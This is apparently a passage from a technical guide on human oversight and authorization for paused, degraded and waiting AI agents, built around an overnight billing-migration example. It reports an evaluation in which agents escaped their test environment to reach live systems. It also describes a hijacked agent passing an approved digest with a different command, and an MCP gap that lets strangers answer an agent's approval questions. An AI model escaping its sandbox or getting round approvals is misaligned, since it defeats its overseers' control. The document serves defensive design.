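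Asking a person to approve each action prevented unsafe actions, but only 36.0% of cases ended correctly. When told to refresh its information and left to decide what to inspect, the agent did refresh in 105 of 150 cases, but only 42.0% of the 150 ended correctly and 15.3% involved an unsafe action. With StateWise, 88.7% of cases in the same comparison ended correctly. For a resumed run, these results favour having the runtime re-read a fixed list of facts over telling the agent to decide what to check.

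The corrections also lasted. StateWise completed every later task correctly in 90.6% of 32 four-task sequences, whereas the agent with uncorrected records did so in none. But each test had only one faulty record, and simulated developers answered the questions. StateWise also needs a reliable way to check each kind of record, which may not exist for an outside company's billing system.

### Checks before the billing agent resumes

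Before the migration continues at 9 a.m., six hours after the pause, the runtime or the operator should complete these checks:

1. Let only one process claim the resumption. In Khan's tests, several processes resumed the same run and each carried out the approved action.
2. Confirm that the code, prompt and tools match the versions in use at 3 a.m. A changed tool can turn €212 into €2.12, and changed workflow code can stop a Temporal replay.
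3. Confirm that the credential works, that each approval is still valid and that the person who gave it is still entitled to. Include any "always approve" decisions in the saved state.
4. Find out what happened to every call with an unknown outcome, allowing time for late changes to appear. If the outcome remains unclear, withhold the retry, or the customer may get a second account.
5. Choose the newest checkpoint that has passed its checks, which may not be the newest one saved. Compare it with the separate list of completed actions so that the agent does not move the same customers again.
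6. Re-read balances, addresses and the results of the 6 a.m. charges, and replace the saved values. The midnight export is out of date, and the agent may not refresh it unprompted.
7. Identify the code that will run again and every side effect in it. An e-mail placed before an interrupt will go out twice unless the runtime reuses its stored result.
8. Check that the services still store the idempotency keys from before the pause, or a repeated request may create a duplicate.
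9. Count this as a recovery attempt and set a limit. If account 6,215 crashes the runtime every time, automatic resumption could otherwise repeat the same failure all day.

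## Degraded and restricted operation

An agent can often keep running with something broken, and this state is usually called "degraded". The word covers three conditions that call for different responses. The agent may perform worse than normal, for example because it has switched to a smaller model. It may lack a part, such as a tool or a monitor. Or someone may have deliberately narrowed its permissions, which makes the run restricted. ASP separates restrictions from the other two conditions by reporting them under governance instead of health, but many dashboards show all three with the same yellow light.

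Three failures in the billing migration show why the difference matters.

If the e-mail service fails, accounts still move correctly, but customers aren't notified. The runtime can store the unsent messages and let the agent continue for a while, since a late notice does little harm.

The audit log records the agent's actions, and an accountant would consult it after a mistake. If it fails, accounts still move and customers still get their e-mails, so everything looks normal. But if the agent starts copying balances incorrectly, the company may not be able to tell which customers it affected. The runtime should switch to a second log at once or stop after the current account.

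**If the main model fails**, the runtime switches to a smaller one. Every tool still works, but the agent may now judge disputed balances badly. The degraded run should therefore also become a restricted one, in which the agent moves routine accounts and leaves disputed ones for later.

| Condition | Response | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Worse performance | Give the agent easier work and tell the people who rely on it | Normal performance returns |
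| Missing part | Use a substitute, or go without for a limited time | The part works again |
| Narrowed permission | Leave the forbidden work alone | Someone entitled restores the permission |

A runtime that treats a restriction as a fault can do damage. If it handles a refused write-off as a tool failure, its recovery routine may look for another tool that produces the same result.

### Reactors with a broken generator

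Nuclear plants have spare safety equipment, so a reactor can keep running safely for a time after one piece fails, but US regulations limit how long. eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* requires each plant's licence to include *limiting conditions for operation*, the "lowest functional capability or performance levels of equipment required for safe operation". If a reactor no longer meets one of these conditions, the company must shut the reactor down or take a remedial action the licence permits. The time allowed for that action is the *completion time*.

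The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes templates for these licence conditions, such as its *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse reactors. An NRC letter to reactor operators explains that the limiting conditions preserve the *single failure criterion*, under which a safety system must still work after any one component fails. A plant with one broken generator has lost that protection, and the completion time limits how long it can go without it.

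For some faults, the licence refers operators to a general rule that requires them to start a shutdown. The industry group TSTF (2021) drafted a change that would give them more time in specific circumstances to make repairs, prepare for the shutdown or ask the NRC for relief.

The regulation also covers equipment that only monitors the plant. A plant must have a limiting condition for the control-room instruments that detect serious deterioration of the vessel and pipes holding the reactor's cooling water. The reactor could run without those instruments, but operators might not notice a leak. Similarly, there should be a limit on how long an agent can run without a working audit log, because its operators might not notice a problem.

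Plants must also test their equipment regularly, because a standby generator can fail without anyone noticing. A fallback model that nobody has tested for months may also have failed unnoticed.

### Airliners with a broken part

Airlines use a *minimum equipment list*, which specifies what may be broken when an aircraft takes off, under what conditions and for how long. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a master list for each type of aircraft. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter but not more lenient. Any item that affects airworthiness and is not on the airline's list must work.

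The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) describes four repair categories. Category A items each have their own time limit, while category B allows three days, C allows ten and D allows 120. The count starts the day after the fault is recorded, so a category B fault recorded at 10 a.m. on 26 January must be fixed by the end of 29 January. After that the aircraft may not fly until the repair is done.

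The FAA's *Master Minimum Equipment List (MMEL)* (2026) for the Boeing 737 includes these entries. Some apply only to certain versions of the aircraft.

| Broken item | Time limit | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One of two inboard cockpit displays | 1 flight-day | Crew can move the engine display to another screen and navigate by ground radio beacons |
| Flight data recorder | 3 flight-days | Cockpit voice recorder works |
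| Up to three of the measurements it must record | 20 days | Cockpit voice recorder works |
| Left or right heater for the airspeed probes | 3 days | Daylight, clear weather, no icing, auxiliary heater works |
| One of two air-conditioning units | 10 days | Aircraft stays at or below 25,000 feet |
| Ice detection system | 120 days | None |

A flight-day is a day on which the aircraft starts at least one flight.

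Most entries combine the time limit with a restriction on use. An aircraft with a broken probe heater may still fly, but not into icing conditions, where it would need the heater. An agent running on a weaker model can likewise keep working as long as it avoids the decisions the stronger model was used for.

The flight data recorder is the closest match to an audit log. An aircraft flies equally well without one, but investigators lose evidence if the aircraft crashes. In 1990, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, asked the FAA to require faster repairs of broken recorders. The following year, the FAA moved recorders to category A, with a three-day limit for repairs. Under the current 737 entry, an aircraft also generally can't leave an airport that the airline has designated for such repairs unless mechanics have tried to fix the recorder and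 failed.

An airline may extend the time limit for fixing a category B or C fault once, by no more than its original length, and should notify the FAA within 24 hours of doing so. Any further extension needs the FAA's approval. The airline must also track each open fault, including the reason for any delay in fixing it.

### A minimum equipment list for the billing agent

An operator could write a similar list before the migration starts. The times below are only illustrative.

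| Not working | May the run continue? | Time limit | At expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail service | Yes, if the runtime stores every unsent message | 12 hours | Pause |
| Audit log, with a second log working | Yes | 1 hour | Pause |
| Audit log, with no second log | Only to finish the current account | None | Pause |
| Main model | Yes, for accounts without a dispute | Until 6 a.m. | Pause and ask the operator |
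| E-mail service and main model | Only to finish the current account | None | Pause |

The last row is included because faults can combine. A customer who receives a notice may spot a wrong balance and complain, so the e-mails are also a check on the agent's work. Losing them matters more when a weaker model does the copying. The FAA similarly warns airlines to consider how one broken item affects another, including what might fail next during the flight.

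Minimum equipment lists apply only up to takeoff. If something fails in the air, pilots follow the flight manual instead, because they can't stop. The migration agent can stop safely between accounts, so the runtime can consult the list before each account, as if it were a new takeoff. If a part fails while an account is half moved, the runtime needs a separate rule for finishing or undoing the move.

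The runtime has to enforce the time limit. If the list exists only as a document, a fault can easily still be there a month later, by which time everyone has got used to the warning.

### Circuit breakers

A person can't approve every switch to a backup, especially when a service fails and recovers several times in one night. Software engineers often automate the switch with a *circuit breaker*, a small program that sits between the caller and a service. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states:

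- **Closed:** Calls go through, and the breaker counts recent failures.
- **Open:** The breaker rejects every call immediately, without contacting the service. A timer runs.
- **Half-open:** When the timer ends, the breaker lets a few trial calls through. If enough of them succeed in a row, it closes. If one fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

The names come from electrical circuits, so "closed" is the healthy state.

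*AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, Amazon Web Services' guidance for teams that run agents, recommends a circuit breaker for every outside service. In its examples, a breaker trips when 50% of calls within a minute return errors or five calls in a row time out, and it attempts recovery every 30 seconds. The following sequence applies the five-timeout threshold and the 30-second interval to the migration's e-mail service, with a ten-second timeout and a requirement of three successful trials.

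| Time | What happens | Breaker |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00:00 | The mail service stops answering | Closed |
| 00:00:10 | The first e-mail times out | Closed, 1 failure |
| 00:01:02 | The fifth e-mail in a row times out | Open |
| 00:01:02 to 00:01:32 | The agent moves about ten accounts, and the runtime stores their e-mails | Open |
| 00:01:32 | The runtime sends a trial message | Half-open |
| 00:01:42 | The trial message times out | Open, timer restarts |
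| Until 04:10 | The same 40-second cycle repeats | Open and half-open in turn |
| 04:10:12 | The service is back, and a trial message succeeds | Half-open, 1 success |
| A few seconds later | Two more trial messages succeed | Closed |

Without the breaker, the agent would wait ten seconds for every e-mail and move fewer than 300 accounts an hour instead of more than 1,200. A fault in the least urgent step would then put all the other steps behind schedule.

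By 04:10 the runtime has stored more than 5,000 e-mails, which it should send gradually. Five more timed out before the breaker opened, so they may or may not have been sent.

If the breaker used real customer e-mails as trial calls, each timeout would add another message with an unknown outcome. Sending trial messages to the company's own test address avoids this. For a billing system, the trial should read data or run a health check, and never create an account.

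Microsoft recommends letting administrators open or close the circuit breaker manually. It also advises against using one breaker for several independent providers, because a fault at one would block calls to the others. If the migration has a main and a backup mail service, each needs its own breaker.

A circuit breaker suits faults that lie outside the agent and end by themselves, as does PackML's Suspended state. It should not lift a restriction. If an operator has withdrawn the agent's permission to write off debts, a successful trial write-off shows only that the withdrawal isn't working.

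### Authority that depends on current evidence

A circuit breaker can detect that the main model is down and call another one, but it can't determine what the other model should be allowed to do. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a way to work this out from the evidence about the agent. The company or person that the agent acts for sets a ceiling *A* on its authority. In slightly simplified notation, the authority it has at time *t* is

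*A*ₑ(*t*) = *F*(*A*, *X*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *C*ₜ, *P*), with *A*ₑ(*t*) ⪯ *A*

*X*ₜ is the present condition of the agent and its surroundings, *E*ₜ is the evidence that currently counts, *C*ₜ is the set of claims that this evidence supports, and *P* is the company's policy. The sign ⪯ means "no more permissive in any respect". A piece of evidence *e* belongs to *E*ₜ only if it passes two tests:

Valid(*e*, *t*) ∧ Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ)

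Suppose the company tested its main model on 1,000 old disputes and, based on the results, lets the agent write off up to €50 without asking. When the smaller model takes over, the test report is still valid, because it is genuine and up to date, but it no longer applies, because it describes a different model. The claim that the agent judges disputes reliably loses its support, and the policy reduces the write-off limit to zero without anyone having to edit it or revoke a credential. Once the main model returns, the report applies again and the limit can go back to €50.

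An agent's authority can also shrink when the agent hasn't changed. Shajari's main example is a trading agent that was tested in normal markets. In a severe market disruption, those tests no longer apply, and the policy might cut the agent's trading limits, require a person's approval or restrict it to making recommendations.

Restrictions must also apply to actions already in a queue. The system gives each version of the agent's authority a number, called an *epoch*, and attaches that number to every action it authorizes under that version. If the system authorizes a trade in epoch 41 and the agent's limit drops before the trade leaves the queue, the change starts epoch 42. The gateway compares the two numbers and rejects the trade. Restoring the old limit later starts epoch 43, so the trade remains invalid and has to be authorized again.

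Shajari tested a prototype with scripted trading scenarios and a simulated broker. The scenarios checked that the system refused anything not explicitly allowed, reduced authority when evidence stopped applying, restored it afterwards, and left it alone when a change was irrelevant. They also checked that different policies led to different authority and that the gateway rejected outdated trades. The tests show that the rules can be implemented in one field, but not that they prevent harm. They also didn't cover the case where an outside broker has already received a trade when the epoch changes.

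The design's main practical difficulty is the evidence. Someone has to specify which conditions each test covers, and if they forget to list the model version, the €50 limit will stay in force after the model is switched. The system also has to detect that something has changed.

### Degradation that nobody announces

A model's output can also get worse without any call failing. If the provider substitutes a weaker model without notice, or a server fault lowers the quality of some answers, the service may still respond promptly under the usual model name. In that case, neither a circuit breaker nor a check of the model name would detect the problem.

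AWS lists silent fallback as a common mistake and recommends notifying users whenever a fallback lowers quality. In Microsoft's worked example, an application displays an on-screen warning when an overloaded database forces it to show stored data. This is good advice for fallbacks that the runtime chooses itself, but it doesn't help when a model gets worse without its provider noticing.

An operator can cover some of that gap by testing the model during the run. Once an hour, the runtime could give it ten old accounts with known correct answers and raise an alarm if it gets more wrong than usual. A test this small would catch a large drop in quality but would probably miss a fault that affects one request in a hundred.

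The runtime should also record which model handled each account, because a dashboard notice disappears when the fault ends. If the company later finds that the smaller model misread balances, it can recheck the accounts that model moved between 3 and 4 a.m. instead of all 10,000.

### When it is safer to stop

A serious objection to all the methods above is that a degraded agent may make thousands of mistakes before anyone looks, whereas stopping it would prevent them. This objection often holds for the billing migration.

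At 3 a.m. the agent has 3,786 accounts left to move. Suppose the main model copies one balance in 1,000 incorrectly and the smaller model one in 100. The main model would then produce about four wrong balances, and the smaller one about 38. An automatic check that catches nine errors in ten would reduce the smaller model's errors to about four, but if the check is what has failed, all 38 would reach customers. The agent should stop, because customers who have not been moved still have a working account in the old system and lose nothing by waiting until morning.

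The answer changes if stopping itself causes harm. If the company has to switch the old billing system off at 6 a.m., leaving 3,786 customers without an account is worse than leaving 38 with a wrong balance. Stopping an agent that blocks fraudulent card payments also does harm, because fraud continues while it is stopped. Similarly, when a US plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel exceeds a safety limit, the eCFR text requires corrective action or a shutdown of the affected process, "unless this action would further reduce the margin of safety".

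Stopping is also better when the failed part is the one that would reveal mistakes, because the operator can't tell how much harm the run is doing. A slow model or a failed mail service shows up in the results. If the audit log and the automatic check were both down, the migration would appear to have fewer problems than it does with a mail fault, and the operator wouldn't know the error rates needed for the calculation above.

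AWS argues against relying on people for every recovery, because doing so scales poorly and can turn routine faults into incidents. That is a good reason to let an agent handle a failed mail service by itself, but less of a reason to let it continue on a weaker model with unchanged permissions. Continuing that way avoids a few hours' delay but may lead to weeks of correcting customers' bills.

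## Waiting for input, approval or renewed authority

When a smaller model takes over the billing migration, it holds the disputed balances until a person decides on them. A run can also wait for a fact, a working credential or permission to continue at all. These waits look alike on a dashboard because the agent is idle and needs something from outside, but they differ in who can supply it and what the agent may do afterwards.

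### Four things a run can lack

Suppose the migration runs into four problems near the end of the night:

- A customer's record contains two addresses, one in Leeds and one in Lyon, and the agent can't tell which is current.
- The company owes a customer a refund of €900, but the agent may pay out only €200 without approval.
- The access token for the new billing system expires.
- The clock reaches 6 a.m. with 400 accounts left. The company allows changes to its live billing systems only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., a period known as a *change window*.

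| State | What is missing | Example | What ends the wait | What the agent may then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awaiting input | A fact | The current address | An answer from someone who knows | Use the fact in work it could already do |
| Awaiting approval | A decision on one action | The €900 refund | A yes or no from someone entitled to decide | Pay that refund, or drop it |
| Awaiting a credential | Proof of authority the agent still has | The expired token | A new token, often issued automatically | Continue as before |
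| Awaiting reauthorization | The authority itself | The closed change window | A new grant from someone entitled to give it | Continue within the new grant |

The expired token and the closed window are easy to confuse, because the billing system may refuse the agent's calls in both cases. If the runtime mistakes the closed window for an expired token, it will request a new one. A token service that has no record of change windows will issue it, and the agent will be changing accounts at 6:05 while the system is charging customers. Before renewing a token, the runtime should check that the agent is still authorized to do the work.

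An answer to an agent's question gives it information but no new authority. If a clerk confirms the Lyon address and adds "and pay her the €900", the runtime should record the address and leave the refund pending, unless the clerk is entitled to approve refunds.

Waits can overlap, just as a pause can overlap with an unanswered proposal. If the finance manager approves the refund at 6:10, the agent still can't pay, because the window has closed. The runtime has to track each missing item separately, along with how much work it holds up, since the missing address affects one account and the closed window affects the whole run.

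### How A2A passes a request up to a person

A2A's "auth required" state covers human approval as well as missing credentials. In the specification's two examples, an agent needs either an access token under OAuth, the common standard for giving one program limited access to another, or a person's approval before a destructive action. A request to approve a write-off or refund therefore fits better under "auth required" than under "input required", which the specification illustrates with a missing flight destination.

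Suppose a finance agent has delegated the migration to the migration agent, which has delegated some cleanup to an agent run by the old billing system's vendor. The vendor's agent wants to delete 300 duplicate invoices and needs approval:

1. The vendor's agent sets its task to "auth required" and attaches a message explaining what it needs.
2. The migration agent, as the client, can correct or reject the request, contact someone who can decide, or supply the authorization itself. It can also pass the request on by setting its own task to "auth required".
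3. The finance agent has the same options. It shows the request to the finance manager.
4. The manager approves, and the resulting credential goes directly to the vendor's agent over a separate secure channel.
5. The vendor's agent may continue at once, without waiting for another message.

The separate channel matters because a credential sent back down the chain would be exposed to every agent on the way. Companies can agree to send it that way, but the specification then recommends encrypting it and making it usable only by the agent that requested it.

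Continuing at once can leave the other agents out of date. The migration agent may still report "auth required" while the deletions are under way. To avoid this, it should subscribe to updates, register an address for notifications or check the task regularly.

*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, an August 2026 article from AGNTCY, an open project that builds identity software for agents, describes a request moving up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. The specification, however, allows each agent to pass the request on but does not require it, so an agent in the middle may resolve it without any person seeing it. The article also presents the state as new in version 1.0, but the state is probably older, because MuleSoft's documentation for a gateway that returns it uses the earlier spelling, "auth-required".

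### What A2A leaves undefined

AGNTCY is right in its main point that A2A defines when an agent requests authorization but not what the answer means. If the finance manager replies "approved", the protocol doesn't specify whether that covers only these 300 invoices or later deletions too, whether the approval ends at 6 a.m., or how the manager can withdraw it. The agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension to A2A has to define all of this.

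A working draft of the specification, which AGNTCY quotes, states this explicitly and adds two rules. An agent must not treat entering the "auth required" state as authorization for any operation. It also must not assume that a credential obtained in that state covers later messages on the same task, unless the developer, the issuer or an extension has specified that it does.

A careless runtime could easily break the rule about entering the state. A client can send messages while the task waits, and a message might be a question such as "which invoices?" or a refusal. A runtime that resumed on any reply would treat both as consent. The released section on in-task authorization contains neither rule, so an agent can conform to version 1.0 without following them.

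A2A also has no field that names the operation a client wants. The receiving agent infers it from free text, so a policy program between two companies has no explicit operation to check. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the client declares the operation and the resources it affects, such as "delete" and "duplicate invoices". The declaration could only narrow the client's existing permissions, because otherwise a client could gain any permission by declaring it.

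A2A's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) is an experimental design for supplying authorization during a task. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) proposes using *verifiable credentials*, signed statements that can show what an agent is qualified to do or whose authority it acts on.

### Binding an approval to the action

To limit the manager's approval to the 300 invoices, the system needs a precise record of what the manager approved and has to compare the agent's actual call with it:

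1. The runtime writes the proposed action in a fixed form, including the tool, every setting and the invoice numbers.
2. It computes a *digest* of that text, a short code that changes if any character changes. SHA-256 is a common method.
3. The approver sees the action and decides. The approval record contains the digest, the approver's identity, the run and an expiry time.
4. Just before execution, the gateway writes the actual call in the same fixed form, computes its digest and compares the two. It also checks that the approval is still valid and that nobody has used it.

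If *c*(*a*) is the fixed form of the approved action *a*, the record holds *d* = SHA-256(*c*(*a*)). The gateway allows a call *a′* at time *t* only if

SHA-256(*c*(*a′*)) = *d*, *t* < *t*ₑₓₚ, and the approval is unused.

The gateway should check the approval and mark it as used in a single operation, so that two processes can't both act on it. It must also compute the digest from the call itself, because a hijacked agent could send the approved digest with a different command.

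The fixed form is necessary because programs can write the same request in several ways, such as with the fields in a different order, and each version has a different digest. A2A already requires the JSON Canonicalization Scheme for the signed documents in which agents describe themselves. The scheme sorts the fields, writes numbers consistently and removes unnecessary spaces. An approval system could use the same scheme, but it should also write out default values so that the approver can see, for example, that a request with no "limit" field has no limit.

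Suppose the vendor's agent finds the 300 duplicate invoices at 2 a.m. and the manager approves their deletion at 2:10. At 2:20 a faulty nightly job marks another 29,700 invoices as duplicates, so 30,000 are marked when the agent starts deleting at 2:30.

| What the approval covers | What happens at 2:30 |
|---|---|
| "Yes" in a message | The agent interprets the answer, and all 30,000 deletions may go ahead |
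| Use of the "delete invoices" tool | All 30,000 go ahead, because the tool is the same |
| The command "delete all invoices marked duplicate" | All 30,000 go ahead, because the command and its digest are unchanged |
| Up to 300 deletions per call, with no limit on calls | One call for 30,000 fails, but 100 calls for 300 each succeed |
| The 300 listed invoice numbers, once | The gateway refuses the call for 30,000 |

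Approving the exact command is unsafe because the digest covers only the command's wording, not the invoices it will match. Listing the invoice numbers fixes this, and the digest is the same length for 30,000 numbers as for 300. If an invoice might change after approval, for example because a customer pays it, the list should also include each invoice's version number.

After the refusal, the agent can delete the 300 listed invoices or propose the larger deletion as a new action. If it proposes the larger deletion, the manager would see that the number of invoices had grown a hundredfold and could ask why.

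AGNTCY gives an example of an approval record for restarting a payment service. The record lists the approver, the agents involved, the task, the action and the one service affected, and it expires thirty minutes after the agent's request. That is precise enough for a restart, but an approval for a deletion would also need to list the records to be deleted. AGNTCY's software does not issue such approval records yet.

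AAuth, a draft protocol for authorizing agents, applies a digest to a whole piece of work, which it calls a *mission*. Hardt (2026) explains in *AAuth Protocol* that with an ordinary identifier, the server could later attach the approval to different text. The digest proves what the person agreed to, but a mission description is prose, so limits on particular actions have to come from elsewhere. If a manager approved "clean up duplicate invoices", the digest would match whether the agent deleted 300 invoices or 30,000.

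### Leases, standing permission and approval of every action

The migration has three side effects per account, or 30,000 in all. Approving each one between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. would require a decision every 0.96 seconds, and nobody can judge an action that fast. The opposite of approving each action is *standing permission*, which lasts until someone withdraws it. A *lease* is between the two. It gives the agent authority that ends at a set time unless someone or something renews it.

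| | Standing permission | One-hour lease | Approval of every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions during the run | None | 8, including the first grant | 30,000 |
| Accounts a faulty agent can still move after the last decision | All that remain | Up to 1,250 | None without another approval |
| If the control server fails | The agent continues | The agent stops within an hour | The agent stops at its next action |
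| Best suited to | Harmless reading | Long runs of similar actions | Rare, large or irreversible actions |

The migration could run under a lease for routine moves and require separate approvals for large refunds and deletions. A ten-minute lease would cut the number of accounts at risk to about 208 but would require 48 decisions a night.

If the runtime renews a lease without checking anything, an agent that is copying balances incorrectly could keep its authority all night. Each renewal should therefore depend on conditions such as a working audit log, a low error rate in a sample of recent accounts and an open change window. A program can check these each hour and wake the operator only if one fails.

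AAuth's tokens work much like leases. Hardt explained in the July revision of the draft that when a token lasts an hour, every party that helped issue it can reconsider each hour. The September revision also prevents a token from outlasting the one the agent used to obtain it, so an agent that presents a token with thirty seconds left gets a new one that lasts at most thirty seconds. Hardt recommends renewing tokens when they have less than five minutes left, starting with the agent's own identity token.

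A lease should also leave time to finish work in progress. If the migration's authority ends at 6 a.m., the runtime should stop starting new accounts a little earlier, so it doesn't leave a customer half moved.

AGNTCY argues against standing authority by citing an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents told to solve a benchmark escaped their test environment and reached Hugging Face's live systems, looking for anything that would help. The example only partly supports the argument, because the agents escaped through an unknown software flaw. Narrower permissions would not have closed that flaw, though they could have limited what the agents could do afterwards.

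IETF's draft *OAuth Scope Aggregation* (August 2026) proposes another way to reduce interruptions, in which the agent works out the smallest set of permissions its whole workflow needs and requests them together. This suits the migration, whose steps repeat, better than an investigation in which the agent discovers its needs as it goes. The agent also holds the permissions for its last step from the start, so a time limit is still useful.

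### Step-up authentication and CIBA

A token may be valid even though the login behind it is too old or too weak for a particular action. *Step-up authentication* handles this case. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth Auth Challenge*, describe a service that refuses the request and returns a challenge, which can specify how strong and how recent the login must be. The client then gets the user to log in again and retries with a new token.

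The IETF standard gives the example of a purchase above a threshold that the service sets by its own logic. In the migration, the token might come from the operator's login at 10 p.m. For the €900 refund, the billing system could require a login less than five minutes old.

Step-up authentication gives good evidence that the right person is present, but it doesn't show that they agreed to a particular refund, so the system still needs an approval tied to that refund. It also requires someone to be available to log in, which is a problem when an agent runs unattended overnight.

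Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), an OpenID Foundation standard, removes the need for a browser on the agent's side. The client sends a request to the identity provider, which prompts the person on a separate device, usually a phone. If the person agrees, the client receives a token. The request can include a short message to help the person recognize what the prompt is about.

CIBA would let the finance manager respond to the migration agent from home. But a message such as "refund €900 to customer 6214" does not itself limit the agent to that payment, so the token or approval record has to set that limit. The system could use CIBA to reach the manager and a digest to restrict what the agent can do with the response.

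### What AAuth adds

Dick Hardt's AAuth covers both functions and adds a way to renew authority. It is an individual proposal that the IETF has not adopted. Its central component is the *person server*, which represents the person or organization the agent acts for and handles their consent.

When a server can't answer a request at once, it returns the status "pending" and an address where the agent can check for the result. It can also specify a requirement. "Interaction" means a user must visit a page, and "clarification" means someone has asked a question. "Approval" means the server is contacting someone itself, for example by push notification or e-mail. While deciding, the person can ask the agent to explain or change its request. The final reply shows whether the request succeeded, was denied or timed out.

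For local actions such as sending a message, the agent asks the person server for permission, specifying the action and optionally its parameters. The server returns "granted" or "denied". It can also approve a list of tools in advance, but the runtime has to enforce that list. Hardt acknowledges that the protocol does not enforce it, because no outside party sees the agent use its tools.

OAuth clients often hold a *refresh token*, which they exchange for new access tokens without consulting the person again. AAuth has no refresh tokens, so when a token expires, the agent must return to the service it wants to use. That service can change the permitted scope, require a step-up or refuse. The person server then makes its own decision. The billing system could therefore refuse to start a renewal at 6 a.m., which would prevent the agent from mistaking the closed window for a routine expiry.

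A mission in AAuth is either active or terminated, with no suspended state. Hardt argues that the person server can't notify an agent that its mission has resumed, so after a long suspension the agent would have to keep checking without knowing when to stop. It is simpler to end the mission and propose a new one that fits the changed circumstances.

This rule is reasonable for a grant of authority, but the run need not end when the grant does. When the change window closes, the migration's mission can end while the runtime keeps the checkpoint and reports "awaiting reauthorization". If the operator approves a new mission for the next night, the agent can continue with the remaining 400 accounts.

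### Who may answer a waiting MCP task

An approval system also has to check who is sending the answer. *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), by Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, reports that the MCP Tasks extension does not require this check. A server can conform to the published text even if it lets anyone who has a task's identifier read the task's result, receive its updates, answer its questions or cancel it.

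In the migration, someone who finds a task identifier in a log file could approve the €900 refund. The server would receive a correctly formed answer to an open question and might resume the task.

The proposal behind the extension contained the requirement. Mindgard found that the specification copies three of the proposal's four security points word for word and omits the one on access checks. The project's conformance tests list the missing requirement but don't test it, because a test can't observe from outside whether a server has made the check. For a similar reason, they don't test the rule that identifiers must be hard to guess, but that rule is still in the specification. Mindgard concludes that the omission was probably an accident, which fits this evidence.

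MCP's redesign made the omission more serious. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that once the protocol stopped keeping sessions, tasks no longer had a natural session to be tied to. Servers check whether a client declares support for the extension, and Model Context Protocol requires an error if the server can handle a request only as a task and the client hasn't declared support. But any client can declare support, so the check doesn't establish who owns a task.

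MCP's main specification requires servers to validate access tokens and keep data from unauthorized parties. Mindgard argues that a server could meet this requirement and still give one user access to another user's task. That reading is somewhat strict, but the requirement includes no rule for who is authorized to use a particular task.

Mindgard found the gap on 27 July and reported it three days later (*The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension*, 2026). Server developers can protect their systems without a change to the extension's text. Mindgard advises them to check every request against the caller's verified identity and reject answers to questions that are not open. They should also return the same error for someone else's task as for one that does not exist, and decide what happens to a task when its owner's credential ends. An approval record that identifies the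 approver adds protection, because the gateway can refuse the refund even if a stranger has answered the task.

### One waiting state with a reason code

A protocol designer might object that a single "waiting" state with a reason code could replace the four waiting states. AAuth largely works this way, with "pending" as the status and the requirement in a separate field. Clients need only one routine for checking on delayed requests, and later versions can add reasons without adding states.

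A code could also carry over between protocols better than a state name. AGNTCY points out that the same approval could appear as "input_required" in MCP and "auth required" in A2A. A shared code for "approval" would show that both refer to one decision. Unlike a choice between four states, a set of codes can also show that a run lacks several things at once, as when the migration needs both a refund decision and a new change window.

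Clients that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP) guide present the requests in an "input_required" task to "the user or model". That is fine for a question about an address, which a model may be able to answer from other records. But if the request is for a refund, a model could approve a payment that needed a person's decision.

The objection is therefore right about the format, provided that the code is mandatory and the runtime enforces a separate exit rule for each reason. Software that doesn't recognize a code should leave the run halted. AAuth similarly forbids an agent to treat a requirement it doesn't recognize as one it can satisfy. A developer can test a single-state design by sending the clerk's answer about the Lyon address to a run that is also awaiting approval of the €900 refund. The runtime should mark the address question as resolved but still refuse to pay the refund.

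## Who may end each state

The clerk who can settle the Lyon address cannot approve the €900 refund. Every other state that halts or limits a run needs a similar rule about who has *exit authority*, the right to end it. A healthy run may sit idle all night if too few people have that right, but if too many do, someone may restart a run without knowing why it stopped.

### Five possible holders

| Who ends the state | Suits | Example in the billing migration | Does not suit |
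|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Waits it began itself | Waiting for the forty-minute export | Anything imposed from outside |
| An automatic condition | Faults that a program can measure and that end by themselves | A rate limit, a mail outage | Withdrawn permissions, suspected hijacks |
| The person who started the run | Missing facts, changes to the task | Which accounts to leave out | A stop that someone else ordered |
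| The person who stopped the run | Ordinary pauses | The pause over a complaint | Faults they can't investigate |
| An independent reviewer | Suspected hijacks, failed checks, large payments | Tracing the calls made after the agent read planted text | Routine stops, which would pile up |

Who should end a state depends on who can tell that its cause is gone and who would benefit from assuming so. The person who started the migration knows the job well but has to finish it by 6 a.m., which gives them a reason to hope the complaint is unfounded. A reviewer has no such deadline but needs time to understand the run. After a suspected hijack, the agent is the least reliable judge of whether the problem is gone.

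Many more people can be allowed to stop a run than to restart it. A mistaken stop between two accounts only delays the migration, so any colleague who sees something odd should be able to order one.

### The worker's own lock

US factories have a strict version of the rule that whoever stopped a machine restarts it. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has a regulation called *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (29 CFR 1910.147), which applies when someone services a machine that could start unexpectedly. The worker cuts off the machine's energy supply and locks the switch or valve. The lock must show who applied it, and OSHA's *Release from Lockout/Tagout* explains that the same worker must remove it.

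A mechanic with an arm inside a machine may be out of sight of the person at the controls. Only the mechanic can be sure whether the arm is still there. Before removing the lock, the mechanic must check that the machine's parts are intact and that no tools or other loose items remain in the work area.

Under the regulation, push buttons and selector switches are not energy-isolating devices, because they only act on the control circuit. Tags are also distinct from locks, since a tag carries a warning such as "Do Not Start" but cannot physically hold a switch in place. Workers who use tags must learn that they "may evoke a false sense of security". An instruction to an agent to wait is a tag in this sense, and a revoked credential is closer to a lock.

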